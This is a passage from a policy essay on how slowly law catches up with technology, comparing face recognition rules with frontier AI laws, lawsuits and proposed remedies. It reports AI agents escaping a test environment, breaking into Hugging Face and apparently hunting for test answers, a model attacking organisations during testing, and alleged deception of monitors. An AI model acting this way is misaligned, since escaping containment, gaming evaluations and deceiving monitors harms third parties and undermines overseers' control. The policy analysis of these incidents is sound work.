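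American states started later but also used old laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 for deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence and that OpenAI falsely assured users the chatbot was safe.

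A month later, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the test's answers.

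OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Twelve weeks later, on 14 October, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against the company. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the suits as a coordinated bipartisan effort. They rely on consumer protection laws and mostly concern harm to children and false assurances of safety. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that they also include complaints about the agents.

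California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the agents on 16 November, just under four months after the announcement. The suit relies on public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

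SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the agents escaped, yet the two claims rest on older law. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident may explain this. It covers a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and deception by a model only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injured nobody could fall outside both. The older law was broad enough to cover what happened, whereas legislators wrote SB 53 around the disasters they feared.

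The fines under the old law are small, though. California can ask for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint once, the total would be $400,000. A court might count more violations, such as one for each misled user. But the orders California wants, which would change how OpenAI tests its models, matter more than the fines.

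Europe is a weaker case for the prediction because enforcers there rely mainly on the new statute. The AI Office's powers began 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about a similar episode, in which Anthropic's model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

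Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Fines can reach 3 percent of yearly sales. But the EU AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

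The prediction held for first steps, as it did for face recognition, but a result can come years after a first step. In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state for $18 billion over the harm its platforms did to teenagers, 34 months after most of those states had sued. At that pace, the October suits against OpenAI would end in the summer of 2029. They probably won't fail the way Vermont's case against Clearview did, because OpenAI has users, money and offices in America.

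### Withheld capabilities

Google announced in 2011 that it had withheld its face search tool, and Clearview got its first police contract 93 months later. The gaps have been much shorter in generative AI. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, and two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy that August. In April 2022 OpenAI restricted its image generator DALL-E 2 to people on a waiting list. That August Stability AI let anyone download a rival, Stable Diffusion, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list a month later. Stable Diffusion's release helped end OpenAI's restraint, and Acquisti had expected competition to have the same effect on companies holding back face recognition.

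In the most prominent recent case, Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Publicly available models have improved a great deal since then. It is harder to date the point at which this restriction stops having an effect than in earlier cases, because somebody would have to run the same hacking tasks on Mythos Preview and each later public model, and record when one first matched it. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind the leading closed models in late 2026, so the wait for a match is likely to be short by the standards of face recognition.

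Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the speed to falling costs. He estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within 12 months, because algorithms improve by some 400 percent a year while computing also gets cheaper. Read literally, a 400 percent improvement is a fivefold gain, so a tenfold fall in cost would require the price of computing to halve in the same year, which is faster than usual. In the 53 months between Clearview's exposure and the signing of the EU's scraping ban, a capability would become about 1,200 times cheaper at the fivefold rate and 26,000 times cheaper at the tenfold rate.

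Regulators can also rely less on restricted release than they could with face recognition, where the harm came from customers. A developer can lose control of a model it has withheld from everyone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on experimental models inside OpenAI, and California alleges that the company deliberately removes safeguards from its models while testing and training them.

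### Uses and capabilities

California fits the prediction that rules on visible uses come first. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* lists two laws on digital replicas of people, one protecting the dead and one covering contracts, that took effect on 1 January 2025, a year before SB 53. Newsom also focused on uses when he vetoed SB 1047. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports his complaint that the bill set standards by a model's size without properly considering whether the model was deployed in a high-risk setting.

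The prediction failed in the EU. The bans on particular practices did apply first, in February 2025, but the duties triggered by a model's computing power followed in August 2025. The duties for high-risk uses, including police face identification software, will not apply until December 2027, 28 months after the duties for powerful models.

The duties for models apply to a few large companies, and one office in Brussels enforces them. The high-risk rules cover thousands of firms and need an authority in each country. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025. The number of bodies that must be ready to enforce a rule may therefore be a more useful predictor of delay than whether the rule concerns uses or capabilities.

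### Deferral and narrowing

Several duties did shrink. SB 53 lacks the "kill switch" and outside audits in earlier Californian proposals, Steptoe notes. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weaker text to technology industry lobbying. But that bargaining came before adoption, as it does with most laws. New York is a better example of shrinking duties, because its legislature passed the RAISE Act and then agreed to cut it back at the governor's request. The EU postponed its high-risk duties by 16 months, and SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that it also gave governments until August 2027 to set up supervised test schemes known as sandboxes.

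By contrast, the EU's duties on frontier developers, and the powers to enforce them, began to apply on the dates set in 2024. California added to its rules on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two more laws, one setting criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a register of AI auditors by 2029. These laws brought back outside checks, in a weaker form, less than a year after SB 53 passed without them.

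Nine days later, CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) that the governor had ordered new safety rules after the summer's incidents, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The governor announced next steps on mandatory standards on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Scandal probably explains the difference, since the incidents happened just before the EU's powers began and while California's legislature was considering the two bills. If the prediction is right, pressure to weaken the frontier duties should return once the incidents fade from the news.

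### Security exemptions

The prediction that governments exempt their own security work has held in every case. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 imposes duties on developers but does not limit how governments use models. These laws are a weak test of the prediction, because no legislature seems to have seriously tried to include such a limit in them.

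Companies have set their own limits on how their models are used, and the American government has resisted those limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Clearview, which wanted British and American police as customers, set no such limits on them. A developer's refusal can delay a government's use of a model, but the government can buy from another frontier company.

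### Where the comparison breaks down

Only a few companies can afford the enormous computing resources that frontier AI needs, whereas Clearview was a small start-up that no regulator had noticed. Ball argues that the small number of frontier firms makes them relatively visible to the law even without a large regulator. This should shorten the lag at the frontier, but it helps much less a year or two later, when the same capability has become cheap and anyone can download a model and strip out its safeguards. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls this the first public mention of a recall in connection with actual incidents. A recall could work for a model that a company hosts, because the company can switch it off, but not for copies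 that people have already downloaded.

Facial recognition and frontier AI also improve at different rates. Face verification errors halved about every 21 months between 1997 and 2010. At that rate, errors fall about sixfold in 53 months, but legislators are still dealing with the same kind of product. In the same time, frontier models can gain abilities that no model had when the bill was drafted.

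Face recognition harms people one at a time, so although the wrongful arrests were serious, lawmakers had years to see a pattern and correct it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days, far less time than any court or regulator needs to act. It did limited damage, but a similar attack on a hospital network or a power company could do much more, and a rule adopted afterwards would not help the victims. If harm of that kind is likely, regulatory lag should be measured from the first demonstration to the first enforceable duty. The most informative face recognition figure is then the 162 months between the Carnegie Mellon experiments and the EU's scraping ban.

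Frontier AI is also harder to measure. NIST can run face recognition programs from different years on the same pictures and compare their false match rates, because the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person doesn't change. Tests for frontier models go out of date quickly as the models master them. A face matcher also behaves the same way whoever is testing it, whereas Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI's models of concealing misbehaviour and trying to deceive the systems that monitor them. A good result on a frontier model's safety test is therefore weaker evidence than a good result in NIST's tests.

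Finally, some AI developers ask for rules, whereas the trade associations in the Commerce Department's face recognition talks refused even a weak rule on consent. When Newsom signed the two laws in September, OpenAI supported both and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. But Microsoft also publicly called for a federal law on face recognition in 2018, and Congress has not passed one. Companies may also prefer a single national rule to stricter state rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the September laws as a Californian regime that could further fragment standards.

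### Three readings of the record

Some readers will conclude that the lag will be long and that governments should prepare for it. Their best evidence is that, by early December 2026, the AI Office had not fined a developer, none of the ten state suits had led to a known judgment, and Congress had not passed the national requirements that OpenAI wanted. Face recognition rules came fastest where a text already existed, so it makes sense to write the rule now and specify the event that will bring it into force. Newsom could respond to the incidents within two months partly because the bill he had vetoed in 2024 gave his agencies a text to revive.

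Others can argue that the lag is already shorter. Three frontier laws passed within 37 months of ChatGPT's release, and the first took 18 months. When OpenAI announced the break-in, the EU's duties had applied for almost a year and California had a statute in force. California's attorney general sued within four months. The defendants are large companies that cannot ignore a California court and, unlike Clearview, cannot easily give up the European market. The adoption dates favor this view, but the evidence on effects supports it much less, since the laws did not prevent the incidents and SB 53 may not even cover the largest one.

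A third group thinks early rules on capabilities would be badly targeted. Even San Francisco's ban, a simple rule about a technology people understood, was too broad at first. Ball reports that thresholds based on a model's computing power missed "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but get much of their ability from extra training after the main run. A fixed threshold also covers more and smaller firms every year as computing gets cheaper. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53's alternative, which is to require transparency first and use the evidence to write later rules.

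The face recognition record supports that caution about detail more than it supports delay, because legislators corrected several early mistakes fairly quickly. The sudden harms that people fear from frontier AI would be harder to reverse than mistakes in a statute, which weakens the case for waiting.

### Proposed remedies

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments measure AI systems continuously instead of through occasional audits. They treated NIST's face tests as a model to build on and listed Clearview among the developments that had caught governments off guard. They predicted that without such monitoring, new products would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

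At least the predicted surprise did happen. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

Monitoring might have revealed Clearview sooner, but it would not have shortened the rest of the delay in regulating face recognition, which had little to do with a lack of information. Even without a law, NIST's tests pushed companies to improve their programs and gave the debate on bias its best evidence.

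The proposal also has a gap, which the July incident exposed. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test products on the market, without privileged access to companies' internal work, but the agents came from models that were not on the market. Only an authority with legal powers could have found out about those models. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had published 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the state still accuses the company of withholding details.

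The AI Office can demand access to models, but its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Ball prefers licensed private regulators. Under his scheme, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and developers could choose whether to join. Those that joined would be protected from tort suits (claims for damages over harm) when customers misuse their models. He argues that competing private bodies would adapt faster than a government agency. Hadfield and Clark make a similar case for regulatory markets.

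The face recognition record gives two reasons to doubt Ball's scheme. First, a voluntary scheme binds only those who join, which was also a weakness of the Commerce Department's code. But Ball's scheme offers a much better reason to join, and it's easier to attract four or five frontier companies than every start-up with a scraper. Second, the scheme rewards companies for joining by protecting them from private suits, and Texas showed how long a law can go unused when private people cannot sue under it. A government that gives up private suits therefore has to be sure that the certifiers, or somebody else, will act.

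How much would be lost depends on the case. Ball would keep consumer protection law, so the states' deception claims could go ahead. California's complaint concerns OpenAI's own tests rather than misuse by a customer. The protection from suits might block Florida's negligence claims. California's new criteria for independent verification organisations are a step towards Ball's model, but they do not include that protection.

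The remaining proposal is a law triggered by a threshold. SB 53 and the EU's duties already use training computation as the threshold. Ball would replace that threshold with rules for whole companies, covering internal models and business practices as well as products. O'Melveny notes that SB 53 requires state agencies to help keep its requirements up to date, so California, at least, expected its threshold to become outdated.

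Rules that take effect only after harm occurs have a poor record, as the Federal Trade Commission's late order against Rite Aid shows. Illinois's biometric privacy law worked faster once people could sue without proving a loss beyond the violation itself.

A trigger based on a demonstrated capability might have worked for face recognition. If Congress had passed the Federal Trade Commission's consent rule in 2012, it could have set the rule to take effect when an independent test showed that ordinary software could identify a stated share of strangers from public photographs. The Carnegie Mellon researchers had already identified strangers this way on a small scale, and software would probably have passed a harder test with a larger gallery before Clearview's first sale. The rule would then have applied without another vote.

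The equivalent test for frontier AI is less reliable because capabilities are hard to measure. Incidents are easier to define. A law could, for example, require a developer to stop a type of test when its agents reach outside systems without permission, and to resume only after an independent review. Such a rule depends on the developer reporting the incident, so it needs whistleblower protections and inspectors with the right to see internal records. It also needs to specify whether it binds government agencies that have come to rely on the technology, the question that decided so many of the face recognition cases. Exempting work for the Pentagon would leave out some of the most dangerous uses.
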